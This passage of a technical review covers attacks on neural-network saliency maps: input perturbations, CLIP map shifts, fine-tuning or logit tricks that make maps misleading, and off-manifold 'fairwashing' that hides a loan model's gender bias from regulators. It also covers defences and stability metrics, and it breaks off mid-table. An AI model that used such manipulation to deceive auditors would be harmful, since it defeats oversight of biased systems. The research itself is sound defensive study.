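Pixel rankings depend on the gaps between scores as well as on curvature. A tiny change swaps pixels with scores of 0.50 and 0.49, but not pixels with scores of 0.50 and 0.10. *Provable Robust Saliency-based Explanations* (2022) therefore trains networks to have wider gaps between scores, without trying to reduce curvature. Other defences do target curvature. In an analysis of a single-layer network, *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) also identifies curvature as the source of unstable maps.

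### What averaging the gradient removes

In the sine example, applying SmoothGrad to $x$ with Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ gives an average gradient in $x$ of

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\cos(100(x+\eta))\big] = e^{-(100\sigma)^2/2}\cos(100x), \qquad \eta\sim\mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2)$$

With $\sigma = 0.05$ the factor in front is $e^{-12.5}$, or about 0.000004. The averaged gradient is practically (0, 1) everywhere, so moving $x$ by 0.031 no longer changes the map. This holds for the exact average, but with only 50 noisy copies, random error would typically leave the score of $x$ about 0.1 away from zero.

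The smoothed map is the gradient of a different function, which is almost exactly $f = y$, so it gives $x$ no importance. But in the original function at $x=0$, raising $x$ by 0.001 raises the output by almost exactly as much as raising $y$ by 0.001. The smoothed map is more useful over larger distances, because $x$ can never contribute more than 0.01 to the output while $y$ can contribute any amount. Sarpong and Commey describe this as a trade-off between locality and stability.

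Dombrowski and colleagues found that smoothing works on real networks too. When they computed the map of a manipulated picture with softplus units and lowered $\beta$, the original map reappeared. Increasing the noise in SmoothGrad had the same effect. An attacker who knows about the smoothing can attack the smoothed map directly, but these attacks were much less successful.

### An attack without access to the weights

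The attacks above need the network's weights and hundreds of steps. Pesce, Wei and Mengaldo (2025), in *EXIAA*, manage with a single step and only the network's predictions and saliency maps:

1. Find the class with the second-highest probability for the picture, for example "cat" for a picture of a dog.
2. Choose another picture that the network assigns to that class with high confidence.
3. Compute this picture's saliency map and select a share of its highest positive scores.
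4. Blend the selected pixel values into the original picture with a small weight $\alpha$.

If $\bar{x}$ is the cat picture, each selected value becomes $(1-\alpha)x + \alpha\bar{x}$, and the rest stay the same. On CIFAR-10, pictures from the runner-up class changed the map at least as much as pictures from any other class.

The main tests used ImageNet photographs and two networks, a ResNet-18 and the vision transformer ViT-B/16. Pesce and colleagues measure how much a map changes by adding up the absolute changes in its scores and dividing by the total size of the original scores. If the original and changed maps have the same total size, the result can reach 200%. The table shows an attack with $\alpha = 0.03$ and 20% of the positive scores, next to Gaussian noise at the corresponding setting. DeepLIFT SHAP averages DeepLIFT maps over several reference pictures.

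| Network and method | Map change, attack | Map change, noise | Confidence change, attack | Confidence change, noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, input gradient | 56.4% | 45.7% | 1.47 points | 0.62 points |
| ResNet-18, DeepLIFT SHAP | 49.0% | 41.9% | 1.45 points | 0.62 points |
| ViT-B/16, input gradient | 57.7% | 30.3% | 0.93 points | 0.29 points |
| ViT-B/16, DeepLIFT SHAP | 88.6% | 41.1% | 1.44 points | 0.29 points |

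On ResNet-18, the attack changes the maps only slightly more than noise does. With 1% of the scores selected, it changes the DeepLIFT SHAP maps less than noise does (11.5% against 15.1%). The transformer's maps are more vulnerable, even though its predictions change less.

The attack also changes the network's confidence more than the noise does, so the rows don't compare equally disruptive changes. Stronger noise, at $\alpha = 0.12$, changed the transformer's DeepLIFT SHAP maps by 99.3% and its confidence by 1.42 points. The attack in the table changed the maps less and the confidence by about the same amount. Stronger noise may be easier to see, so the attack could still be harder to notice. But these results are better evidence that the maps are unstable in general than that injecting parts of a cat is an especially effective way to change them.

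### Attacking the maps of a vision-language model

*Right Predictions, Misleading Explanations* (Babadi and Karimipour, 2026) extends the test to CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text. CLIP turns a picture and each of several captions into vectors, and predicts the caption whose vector is most similar to the picture's. Babadi and Karimipour make a map by comparing a caption's vector with the vector of each patch of the picture.

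The X-Shift attack changes the picture so that some patches become more similar to a different text, such as "ground", while an additional term preserves the original prediction. The result is measured by intersection over union (IoU), the number of top-ranked patches that two maps share divided by the number that appear in either. An IoU of 1 means that both maps have the same top-ranked patches, and lower values mean a more successful attack.

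| Pictures | CLIP ViT-B/16 | CLIP ViT-B/32 | CLIP ViT-L/14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 0.487 | 0.450 | 0.551 |
| MS-COCO | 0.611 | 0.556 | 0.583 |
| Flickr30k | 0.841 | 0.867 | 0.727 |

An IoU of 0.5 means that two thirds of the top patches stayed in the top set. The attack therefore replaced roughly a third of them on ImageNet, but only about a tenth on Flickr30k for two of the three models. Changes designed for one model also affected the others to some extent. With ViT-B/32 as the source, the IoU was 0.588 on ViT-B/16, close to the 0.575 on ViT-B/32 itself. There is no comparison with random noise, so it is unclear how much of these shifts the attack's objective caused.

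The paper's ablation raises the same doubt. Removing the term that is supposed to move the map lowered the IoU from 0.786 to 0.724. The map therefore changed more without the term, although the paper describes this version of the attack as barely altering it. The patches' similarity to the target text was slightly higher with the full attack (0.2406 against 0.2364), so the term may have had a small effect on the direction of the change.

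Babadi and Karimipour also argue that ordinary attacks, which aim to change the label, don't shift maps in the same way. But in their comparison, those attacks moved the maps further. On ViT-L/14, the IoU was 0.15 to 0.20 for the ordinary attacks and 0.225 for X-Shift. The comparison isn't fair, because the ordinary attacks could change each pixel by 32 times as much and changed the label, as intended, while X-Shift preserved it.

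The evidence that the predictions stayed stable is weaker than it looks. In the main experiments, no caption's probability changed by more than 0.004 on average, but attacks that did change the label moved the probabilities by only 0.001 to 0.006. The formula for the prediction term leaves out the scaling that CLIP normally applies before the softmax. If the researchers computed the probabilities this way, all captions would have had nearly equal probabilities, and small changes would be little evidence of stability. A better check is whether the top caption stayed the same.

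### Whether the map or the network is at fault

Ghorbani and colleagues reject the idea that their results show the saliency methods are broken. After the attack, the output responds differently to tiny changes in the picture than it did before, and the input gradient measures both responses correctly. In the road example, the left stretch sets the logit before the change and the right stretch sets it afterwards, so a map that stayed the same would be wrong.

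In *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores*, Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2021) make a broader version of this argument about text classifiers. The same label is weak evidence that a network used the same reasoning, because a network with two classes would give the same label half the time even if its reasoning were random. An attack may therefore change the reasoning without changing the label, and a faithful map would then have to change too.

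This objection is stronger against attacks that preserve only the label than against the attack by Dombrowski and colleagues, which kept the whole output vector nearly constant. But identical outputs can come from different hidden activations, as Zhang and McMillan's insertion-optimised maps showed. Comparing the hidden activations for the original and manipulated pictures would test the objection directly. If they hardly differed but the map changed completely, it would be hard to attribute the new map to a change in the network's reasoning.

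*What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022) distinguishes the map's sensitivity from the model's. A faithful map of a highly sensitive model must be sensitive too, so instability is clearly a problem only when the map varies more than the model does. *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations* (2019), an earlier version of the paper by Yeh and colleagues, proves that if a map is much more sensitive than the model, its infidelity must be high somewhere near the picture.

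The sine example shows why both sides have a point. For a step of 0.001 in $x$, the gradients at $x=0$ and $x=\pi/100$ correctly predict the change in the output. For a step of 0.1 they fail badly:

| Starting point | Predicted drop when $x$ falls by 0.1 | Actual drop |
|---|---|---|
| $x = 0$ | 0.100 | −0.005 |
| $x = \pi/100$ | −0.100 | 0.005 |

Both predictions are about 20 times too large and have the wrong sign. The gradient therefore gives the function's slope correctly but poorly predicts what would happen if someone removed an input or changed it substantially, which is what people who look at a saliency map usually want to know.

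For CLIP, the method seems more at fault. The map compares the patch vectors with a caption, but the prediction depends on the vector for the whole picture. In a standard vision transformer, the final patch vectors don't feed into the prediction, so an attack can change them without changing anything the prediction uses. The map also doesn't measure the network's sensitivity, so it can't be defended as a correct report of that sensitivity.

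In *Rethinking Robustness*, Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025) try to separate faults in the saliency method from faults in the network. They compare only pictures that are close to each other and for which the network's logit for the predicted class differs by no more than a fixed amount. To find such pictures, they train a small image generator on about 1,500 copies of the original, with an extra loss based on the logit. They score the method by the average distance between its maps.

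One study compared saliency methods on well-trained and poorly trained networks. An existing sensitivity score ranked Integrated Gradients last on a CIFAR-10 network with 83.9% accuracy, but fourth on one with 56.9%. The study's new score ranked the methods in the same order on both. That is useful for judging the method alone, but a consistent ranking isn't necessarily correct, since a method that drew the same disc on every image would get a perfect score.

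The limit on the logit was also loose. For the generated pictures shown in the paper, the logit could differ from the original's by up to 5, which changes the odds of the predicted class by a factor of about 150 if the other logits stay the same. Dombrowski and colleagues held the outputs far more constant and still changed the maps, so requiring similar logits doesn't rule out manipulation.

Kiourti and colleagues also found that SmoothGrad was the second most robust method but had the lowest fidelity, which they measured by how well a map's summed scores predict the effect of removing pixels. *Input-Dependent Fisher Information for Local Sensitivity Analysis of Medical Image Classifiers* (2026) treats a large change in the map as a sign that the map responds to the network, because the paper's perturbations push the prediction itself in an adversarial direction. It warns that such a change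 alone is not evidence of faithfulness.

An attack would be more informative if it included a removal test on the manipulated picture. For the map that spells out a sentence, the test would remove the pixels under the letters and compare the drop in class score with the drop from removing random pixels in equally compact shapes. If removing the letter pixels lowers the score no more than removing the random ones, the map is misleading about what the network relies on, even though it is the exact gradient. If it lowers the score much more, the attack has changed which parts of the picture the network depends on, and the new map correctly reflects that change.

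## Changing the network to change the map

Model manipulation changes the network rather than the pictures. The manipulator adjusts the weights so that the saliency maps become misleading while the network's accuracy stays about the same. Weight randomisation also changes the weights, but it destroys the accuracy. Input manipulation needs a new change for every picture, whereas a manipulated network produces misleading maps for unaltered pictures.

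*Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation* (Heo, Joo and Moon, 2019) gives the example of a developer whose network predicts people's income partly from their race and sex. A regulator might ask for saliency maps to check for such a bias, and the developer could alter the network to change the maps instead of removing the bias. Without the original network, the regulator would have nothing to compare the maps with.

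### Four kinds of altered map

Heo and colleagues fine-tuned three ImageNet networks, VGG19, ResNet50 and DenseNet121, to minimise

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{class}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{map}}$$

The first term is the usual classification error. The second, weighted by $\lambda$, measures how far the maps are from what the manipulator wants. The table shows how often the manipulation worked on Grad-CAM maps, with the loss of accuracy in percentage points in brackets.

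| Aim | VGG19 | ResNet50 | DenseNet121 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highlight a frame around the edge | 89% (0.9) | 97% (1.9) | 82% (0.7) |
| Lower the scores of the top-ranked pixels | 96% (0.3) | 100% (1.4) | 98% (1.3) |
| Move the map's centre of mass | 81% (1.8) | 67% (1.4) | 73% (2.0) |
| Swap the maps for "elephant" and "fire engine" | 1% and 70% (1.2) | 76% and 88% (0.2) | 4% and 0% (2.7) |

The first three rows come from 10,000 validation pictures that the manipulation didn't use. The swap has a separate figure for each class, measured on 200 composite pictures that contain both objects. The swap was much harder to achieve than the other aims and failed almost completely on DenseNet121.

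The success rates depend on cut-offs that the researchers chose by looking at example maps, and some are lenient. For example, a map counted as a success if its mean squared error from the frame was below 0.2. The frame covers about half of the picture, and even a map of 0.5 everywhere would have an error of only 0.25.

Manipulating the maps of one method sometimes changed those of another. When Heo and colleagues aimed the frame manipulation at LRP on ResNet50, it also succeeded on 42% of the Grad-CAM maps, but aiming it at Grad-CAM succeeded on only 0.8% of the LRP maps. Comparing two methods might therefore expose a manipulation, unless the manipulator has targeted both.

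Other defences had mixed results. Adding random noise to the weights didn't reveal the manipulation, and an adversarially trained ResNet50 could still be manipulated. SmoothGrad was harder to manipulate. Making its maps visibly wrong on VGG19 lowered the network's top-5 accuracy (the share of pictures whose correct class is among the network's five best guesses) by about 10 points.

### Whether the network's reasoning changed

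As with input attacks, a new map is misleading only if the network still relies on the old evidence. Similar overall accuracy is not enough to establish this. After the swap aimed at LRP on VGG19, for example, top-5 accuracy on fire engines fell from 94% to 78%, though that is only eight of 50 pictures.

Heo and colleagues therefore ran a removal test on DenseNet121 after manipulating it to lower the scores of the pixels Grad-CAM had ranked highest. They removed pixels from 10,000 pictures in the order given by the original map, in the order given by the new map, or at random, and measured the average drop in the class score (AOPC).

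The curves for the two networks were almost identical with the original map's order. With the new map's order, both networks' scores fell more slowly than with a random order. The manipulated network therefore still depended on the pixels that the original map had marked, while its new map marked other pixels.

This is good evidence that the new map was wrong, because the test uses the manipulated network itself. But it covers only one network, one saliency method and one kind of manipulation, and a removal test can't show whether the hidden activations stayed the same. The swapped maps would be more interesting to test, since the accuracy on fire engines suggests that some of the network's computation did change.

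Viering, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *How to Manipulate CNNs to Make Them Lie*, avoid much of this uncertainty by adding parts to VGG-16 that leave its outputs practically unchanged. In one version, the Grad-CAM map was a smiley face for every picture. Accuracy was 71.592% before the change and 71.594% after it, a difference the researchers attribute to rounding. In another version, the maps highlighted a particular sticker whenever it appeared in a picture but otherwise looked normal, so checking the maps of ordinary pictures would not reveal the manipulation.

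Viering and colleagues appeal to Sundararajan and colleagues' requirement that networks with the same outputs get the same map. Even without that requirement, the smiley face is hard to defend, because the activations behind it are the same for every picture and so can't explain why the network calls one picture a dog and another a car.

They argue that Grad-CAM relies on unstated assumptions about the network, and that ordinary training might produce a network that violates them. They don't conclude that Grad-CAM is broken, since it has proved useful on normally trained networks. Their own manipulation would be easy to spot because it changes the network's architecture, whereas the fine-tuning by Heo and colleagues changes only the weights.

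### Adding the same function to every logit

One reason such manipulation is possible is that the softmax depends only on the differences between logits. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, add an arbitrary function $g(x)$ of the picture to every logit $q_i$:

$$\tilde{p}_i = \frac{e^{q_i+g}}{\sum_j e^{q_j+g}} = \frac{e^{g}\,e^{q_i}}{e^{g}\sum_j e^{q_j}} = p_i, \qquad \nabla(q_i+g) = \nabla q_i + \nabla g$$

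The probabilities stay the same for every possible picture, but the gradient of each logit changes by $\nabla g$, which can be anything.

Suppose a network has two inputs, a face $x_1$ and a corner $x_2$. Its logits are $2x_1$ for "dog" and 0 for "cat". The gradient of the dog logit is (2, 0), so the map marks the face. Adding $10x_2$ to both logits changes this gradient to (2, 10), so the map now marks mainly the corner, even though the corner still has no effect on the probability of either class.

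Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores*, demonstrated this on VGG19 with a shared term that depends on the activations in the top left corner. Grad-CAM correctly located a football when applied to the original network, but it highlighted the top left corner when applied to the altered one. The same happened with other classes and pictures. Maps computed from probabilities instead of logits didn't change.

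In *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* (2023), they explain why. The derivative of a class probability with respect to an input or activation $x$ is

$$\frac{\partial p_c}{\partial x} = p_c\left(\frac{\partial q_c}{\partial x} - \sum_i p_i\,\frac{\partial q_i}{\partial x}\right)$$

A shared term adds $\partial g/\partial x$ to the first part inside the brackets. It adds the same amount to the second part, because the probabilities sum to 1, so the two additions cancel.

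Probabilities also have a drawback, because when the network is almost certain, $p_c$ is close to 1 and its gradient is close to zero. Lerma and Lucas therefore suggest keeping logits for Grad-CAM and using probabilities for methods such as Integrated Gradients, which also collect gradients from less certain points along a path. But *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) found that CAM methods tended to do better with probabilities and integration-based methods with logits, though the difference shrank as the number of classes grew.

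Lerma and Lucas also tried the logarithm of the probability, and for Grad-CAM the result was barely distinguishable from using the probability, as expected from $\nabla p_c = p_c \nabla \log p_c$. For any one picture, $p_c$ is a single number, so the two maps differ only in scale.

Using probabilities doesn't protect against every manipulation. Srinivas and Fleuret point out that a tiny, fast ripple, like the sine term in the earlier input-attack example, can also change a probability's slope a lot while hardly changing its value.

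### Why ordinary gradient maps still look sensible

If logit gradients can be anything, why do those of ordinary networks tend to highlight objects? Srinivas and Fleuret suggest that the logits also contain information about what pictures of each class typically look like. Exponentiating a logit and rescaling it gives a probability distribution over pictures, and the logit's gradient then points towards pictures that are more typical of the class. A gradient map might therefore outline a dog because dogs look like that, even if the network uses only the ears to tell dogs from cats.

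They tested this by training ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-100 to bring the implied distribution closer to the real one or push it further away. Bringing it closer made the gradient maps clearer and better at identifying unimportant pixels, which the researchers checked by removing the lowest-ranked pixels. These maps also identified unimportant pixels in the ordinary network better than that network's own gradients did.

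This last result fits their explanation but doesn't prove it. The clearer maps may just be less noisy, and a network trained to have small gradients produced similar improvements without any explicit training on the distribution of pictures.

Srinivas and Fleuret also recommend that removal tests measure the drop in probability or accuracy rather than in a logit, because a change in a logit includes any change in the shared term, which has no effect on the classification.

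### Directions that the data leave free

Manipulation is also possible for a reason that doesn't depend on the softmax. Natural pictures are a tiny fraction of all possible pixel grids. Training determines how the network responds to changes that turn one natural picture into another, but a gradient also measures its response to changes that never occur in the data.

Anders, Pasliev and colleagues (2020), in *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent*, illustrate this with an invented bank that decides on loans. Its classifier gives gender a weight of 0.9 and income a weight of 0.1. The bank then adds the applicant's taxes as an input. Taxes are always 40% of income, so this quantity is zero for every applicant:

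$$0.4\,x_{\text{income}} - x_{\text{taxes}} = 0$$

Adding 1,000 times this quantity to the score does not change any decision. But the gradient for gender, income and taxes changes from (0.9, 0.1, 0) to (0.9, 400.1, −1000), so gender now seems almost irrelevant. The new gradient correctly describes what would happen if income rose and taxes stayed the same, but no real applicant is in that position.

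Anders and colleagues prove a general version of this. Suppose the data lie on a smooth surface with $d$ dimensions inside a space of $D$ pixels. For any classifier with bounded gradients and any target map $h^t$, there is another classifier with the same outputs on all the data and a map $h$ that satisfies

$$\mathrm{MSE}(h, h^t) \le \frac{d}{D}$$

when the scores are scaled to lie between −0.5 and 0.5. For Fashion-MNIST they estimated about 30 dimensions among 784 pixels, which gives a bound of 0.04. The theorem covers input gradients, gradient times input and the basic form of LRP.

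The theorem doesn't show that fine-tuning can find such a classifier, so the paper tests this on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. The target map was a picture of the number 42, and the manipulated maps had a structural similarity (SSIM) of about 0.8 with it on test images. A single network could manipulate the maps from input gradients, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients together, so comparing the three methods would not have exposed the manipulation. Accuracy fell by at most 0.24 percentage points on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST and by 0.4 to 0.9 points on CIFAR-10.

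Methods that don't use gradients can have the same weakness. LIME fits a simple model to a classifier's outputs on altered copies of the input. Both LIME and a common version of SHAP query the classifier on inputs unlike the real data. Sarpong and Commey describe how a classifier can discriminate on real data but behave differently on those queries, so that the explanation looks harmless.

### Projecting the map onto the data

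As a remedy, Anders and colleagues propose keeping only the part of the gradient that lies along the data. In the loan example, this removes the part in the direction (0, 0.4, −1). Both the original and the manipulated gradient then become about (0.9, 0.086, 0.034), and gender is again the most important input.

For pictures, the researchers had to estimate the directions within the data. On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, they fitted a flat surface through each picture's nearest neighbours. CIFAR-10 pictures have no neighbours close enough for this, so the researchers trained autoencoders, networks that compress pictures and reconstruct them. The training took about 48 hours on four graphics processors, and they expect ImageNet to be even harder. Projected maps were much more robust on Fashion-MNIST, even when the manipulation targeted them directly.

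A network can be sensitive to changes that never occur in natural pictures. The projection discards this information, which is useful to someone worried about adversarial attacks on the predictions. The projected map also depends on the autoencoder's estimate of the data, so part of what it shows may come from the autoencoder.

Bordt, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022), in *The Manifold Hypothesis for Gradient-Based Explanations*, measured how much of an ordinary map lies within the data directions by dividing the length of the projected map by the length of the full one. With $d$ data directions and $D$ pixels, the ratio for a random map would be about $\sqrt{d/D}$, or 0.1 for their version of MNIST, which has 10 directions and 1,024 pixels. On all six datasets, the ratio for plain gradients was above the random level but below the ratios for SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients and gradient times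 input.

A higher share doesn't make a method safe from manipulation, since Anders and colleagues manipulated two of those three methods. A clean projected map can also be unfaithful. Bordt and colleagues point out that the projected part of a map always has visible structure, even if that structure doesn't mark what mattered to the classification.

They also show that a network can classify new pictures well even if its gradients don't follow the data. Training can make the gradients follow the data more closely. *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (Srinivas and Bordt, 2023) shows that gradients lie approximately within the data directions if the network is less sensitive to changes outside those directions than to changes within them.

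### Subtracting the average of the other logits

Piland, Sweet and Czajka (2025), in *DiffGradCAM*, propose a cheaper defence against shared terms. They replace the class logit in Grad-CAM with its difference from the mean of the other $C-1$ logits:

$$\Delta^c = q_c - \frac{1}{C-1}\sum_{j\neq c} q_j$$

Adding the same term to every logit doesn't change the difference between logits. The gradient of this difference also doesn't vanish when the network assigns nearly all the probability to one class, as the gradient of a probability does.

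On four ordinary ImageNet networks, the new maps were almost identical to Grad-CAM maps, with a mean squared error below 0.001. This is probably because training does little to build up a shared term in a network's last layer. The error signals to the logits are $p_i - 1$ for the correct class and $p_i$ for the others. These sum to zero, so training on classification error never changes the sum of the classes' weights in that layer. That sum starts out small relative to the number of classes, and the common penalty on large weights shrinks it further. This suggests that shared terms are mainly a problem when someone adds them deliberately.

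To test the defence, Piland and colleagues created a benchmark called SHAM (Salience-Hoax Activation Maps). They fine-tuned the four networks for one epoch to produce maps that highlight a frame around the edge. To make the false maps more realistic, they matched the frame's size to the typical spread, measured by entropy, of maps from networks trained with saliency guidance. The table shows the mean squared change in the maps of 5,000 pictures, scaled from 0 to 1.

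| Map | DenseNet-121 | ResNet-50 | Inception-v3 | ConvNeXt-Tiny |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.102 | 0.232 | 0.255 | 0.111 |
| Mean-difference Grad-CAM | 0.046 | 0.057 | 0.040 | 0.115 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.030 | 0.063 | 0.035 | 0.148 |
| Mean-difference Grad-CAM++ | 0.028 | 0.052 | 0.036 | 0.144 |

On ResNet-50, subtracting the mean reduced the change by three quarters. Grad-CAM maps with and without the subtraction were nearly the same before fine-tuning, so the manipulation probably worked largely through a shared term. On ConvNeXt-Tiny, subtracting the mean didn't reduce the change, which suggests that the manipulation worked differently. The data also allow the differences between logits to change, and the experiments don't include an attack on the mean-difference map itself.

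Grad-CAM++ changed less than mean-difference Grad-CAM on two of the four networks, although it doesn't subtract anything. According to Lerma and Lucas, it is practically equivalent to Grad-CAM with only the positive gradients, so a shared positive term wouldn't cancel, and its stability must have another cause. Subtracting the mean from Grad-CAM++ made little further difference.

### The missing comparisons

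The size of the change doesn't show which map is right. If fine-tuning made the network rely more on the edges of the picture, Grad-CAM's map should have changed, and a map that stayed the same would be misleading. Piland and colleagues decided against insertion and deletion tests, arguing that these measure how an explanation responds to altered pixels, while their benchmark measures how vulnerable it is to altered activations.

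That is a reason to treat the two measurements as separate, but not to omit either. Heo and colleagues used a removal test to show that their manipulated network still relied on the original evidence, and the same test could have shown which of the SHAM maps were faithful. The test would need to use probabilities or accuracy, so that a shared term couldn't affect the result.

Piland and colleagues also don't report a control with ordinary fine-tuning. They compare untouched networks with manipulated ones, but an extra epoch of normal training would probably change the maps somewhat too. In their SHAM comparison, any change counts, so it's unclear how much of the 0.111 for Grad-CAM on ConvNeXt-Tiny came from the manipulation. Heo and colleagues need such a control less for their frame manipulation, because they measured how close the maps came to a chosen target, and normal training is unlikely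 to produce a frame.

The accuracy of the ImageNet networks after SHAM fine-tuning is also missing. The evidence that SHAM preserves accuracy comes from a different task, in which DenseNets sorted iris images into seven classes, such as real eyes, printouts and textured contact lenses. Networks trained with SHAM scored 0.977, compared with 0.972 for networks trained with human-drawn maps. For ImageNet, a network fine-tuned for one epoch on classification error alone would provide the baseline for both accuracy and map changes.

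## Measuring stability under noise and harmless changes

Researchers also measure how much maps vary when nobody is attacking, such as when a camera adds grain or software compresses the picture. For most of their scores, the evaluator makes slightly altered copies of a picture, computes a map for each copy and measures its distance from the original map. These scores differ in how the evaluator chooses the copies and what they divide the distance by.

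### The local Lipschitz estimate

A function is Lipschitz continuous if its output never changes by more than a fixed multiple of the change in its input. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, estimate this multiple for the maps around a single picture:

$$\hat{L}(x) = \max_{x' \in B_\varepsilon(x)} \frac{\lVert M(x) - M(x')\rVert_2}{\lVert x - x'\rVert_2}$$

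Here $M(x)$ is the map of picture $x$, and $B_\varepsilon(x)$ contains every picture whose pixel values all lie within $\varepsilon = 0.1$ of those in $x$. The denominator corrects for the size of the change to the picture, since a larger change normally changes the map more.

To find the largest ratio, they used Bayesian optimisation, which uses earlier results to choose each new picture. The search tried 200 pictures per estimate, or 40 for LIME and SHAP, which are slower. It looks for the worst case, so the estimate falls somewhere between a noise test and an attack. On MNIST digits, the search found pictures that considerably changed the maps of every method. LIME's maps changed the most, even though the search tried fewer pictures for it.

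The search was too slow to run on more than a few ImageNet photographs. In one, a photograph of a bull mastiff, it changed the gradient map dramatically but lowered the network's confidence only from 0.7308 to 0.7307.

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola say that no particular value is ideal, so the estimate is useful only for comparisons. Even comparisons need care, because multiplying every score in a map by 10 also multiplies the estimate by 10.

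ReLU networks cause another problem because their gradients can jump. In the invented car classifier, the gradient for the two stretches of road jumps from (10, 0) to (0, 10), a distance of about 14, when the right stretch overtakes the left one. A change of 0.001 in the picture across the jump gives a ratio of about 14,000, and a change of 0.0001 gives about 140,000. The true maximum is infinite, so the estimate mostly reflects how close to the jump the search landed.

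### Maximum and average sensitivity

Yeh and colleagues, who also introduced infidelity, avoid this problem by leaving out the denominator:

$$\mathrm{SENS}_{\max}(x) = \max_{\lVert x'-x\rVert \le r} \lVert M(x') - M(x)\rVert$$

This measure stays finite as long as the scores do. For each picture, they made 50 copies, randomly changed each pixel by at most $r = 0.1$, and took the largest distance. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a change of 0.1 is about 25 steps on the usual 0-to-255 scale, so the noise may be visible. The definition doesn't require the copies to keep the original label.

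They also scaled every map to length 1, so the distance $d$ between two maps is 0 if the maps are identical and 2 if they are exact opposites, and their cosine similarity is $1 - d^2/2$. The table shows averages over 50 ImageNet photographs. "Square" is the map that minimises infidelity when the test removes square patches.

| Map | Maximum sensitivity | Infidelity |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.93 | 0.24 |
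| Guided backpropagation times input | 1.09 | 0.15 |
| Gradient times input | 1.16 | 0.25 |
| Square | 1.33 | 0.04 |

A distance of 1.16 corresponds to a cosine similarity of only 0.33. The Square map has by far the best infidelity, as its design guarantees, but the worst sensitivity. Part of its instability may come from fitting thousands of scores to 20,000 random patch removals. On MNIST, which has far fewer pixels to fit, it was the most stable of the maps that include multiplication by the input.

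The largest of 50 distances depends on the number of copies, because drawing more copies can raise it but never lower it. Average sensitivity doesn't have this bias. Bhatt, Weller and Moura (2020), in *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations*, define it as

$$\mathrm{SENS}_{\mathrm{avg}}(x) = \int_{\mathcal{N}_r(x)} D\big(M(x), M(z)\big)\, P_x(z)\, dz$$

where $D$ is a distance between maps and $P_x$ says how likely each neighbour $z$ is. The neighbourhood $\mathcal{N}_r(x)$ contains only inputs from the dataset that lie within $r$ of $x$ and give the same output. This suits tables of data, but two photographs are rarely close enough to count as neighbours, so evaluators usually average over noisy copies.

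The maximum and average scores often put saliency methods in the same order. In *Playing the network backward*, they were 1.448 and 1.072 for plain gradients, 1.207 and 0.951 for Integrated Gradients, and 0.726 and 0.586 for SmoothGrad.

Both Yeh and colleagues and *Evaluations and Methods for Explanation through Robustness Analysis* (2020) point out that a constant map gets a perfect zero on all of these scores. Stability scores are therefore informative only alongside a test that a constant map would fail, such as a removal test.

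### Dividing by the change in activations or logits

The scores so far assume that the network treats similar pictures similarly. *Rethinking Stability for Attribution-based Explanations* (Agarwal, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) shows that this can be false even when the label stays the same. In a small two-class network, some noisy copies of an input kept their label, but their hidden activations moved close to those of the other class, so a faithful map should change for these copies.

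They propose three scores with the same numerator, the relative change in the map:

$$\Delta_M = \left\lVert \frac{M(x)-M(x')}{M(x)}\right\rVert$$

The division applies to each score separately, so methods whose scores have very different sizes become comparable. Each stability score is the largest value of $\Delta_M$ divided by another change, over all copies $x'$ that keep the original label:

| Score | What divides $\Delta_M$ | What the division corrects for |
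|---|---|---|
| Relative input stability | $\lVert (x-x')/x \rVert$ | The size of the noise |
| Relative representation stability | $\lVert (h(x)-h(x'))/h(x) \rVert$ | The change in hidden activations $h$ |
| Relative output stability | $\lVert q(x)-q(x') \rVert$ | The change in the logits $q$ |

If the divisor is almost zero, a small constant takes its place. Higher values mean less stability, despite the names.

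Suppose noise changes a picture by 1% and its map by 50%. The relative input stability is 50, no matter how much the network's hidden activations change. If the activations change by only 2%, the relative representation stability is 25, which suggests that the map exaggerates a small change. If the activations change by 50%, the relative representation stability is 1, because the map changed by the same percentage.

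This connects robustness with activation faithfulness only loosely. The score penalises a map only for changing more than the activations, so it misses maps that change in the wrong place or fail to change at all. It also counts every unit, as squared error and cosine similarity do, so it would not penalise a large change in the map if noise affected only the brick detector in the earlier example.

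Agarwal and colleagues tested the scores on datasets about bank clients, criminal defendants and people's incomes. They took 100 test records from each dataset and made 50 noisy copies of each record, using noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 for continuous values. SmoothGrad did best on representation and output stability, by 12.7% on average. *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* (2026) still lists all three scores among existing measures of stability.

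Relative changes are harder to use with images. A saliency score that rises from 0.001 to 0.01 has changed by 900%, while one that falls from 0.5 to 0.4 has changed by 20%, so faint background pixels can dominate the result. The division is also undefined when the original value is zero, as it often is for black pixels and for many pixels in a Grad-CAM map, unless the software adds a small constant. The choice of constant could affect the stability score more than the saliency method does.

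### Shifting every picture by the same amount

With random noise, it is hard to rule out that the network's reasoning changed too. Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, use a change that has no effect on the network's computation. They trained a network on MNIST digits with pixel values from 0 (black) to 1 (white). They then subtracted 1 from every pixel and made a second network that compensates for the shift. If $m$ is the shift, $w$ the weights of a unit in the first layer and $b_1$ its constant term, the new constant term is

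$$b_2 = b_1 - w^{\top}m \quad\text{so that}\quad w^{\top}(x+m) + b_2 = w^{\top}x + b_1$$

Every unit in the first layer receives the same total input as before, so all hidden activations and outputs are identical. Both networks are 98.3% accurate. Any difference between their maps must come from the saliency method.

| Method | Effect of the shift on the map |
|---|---|
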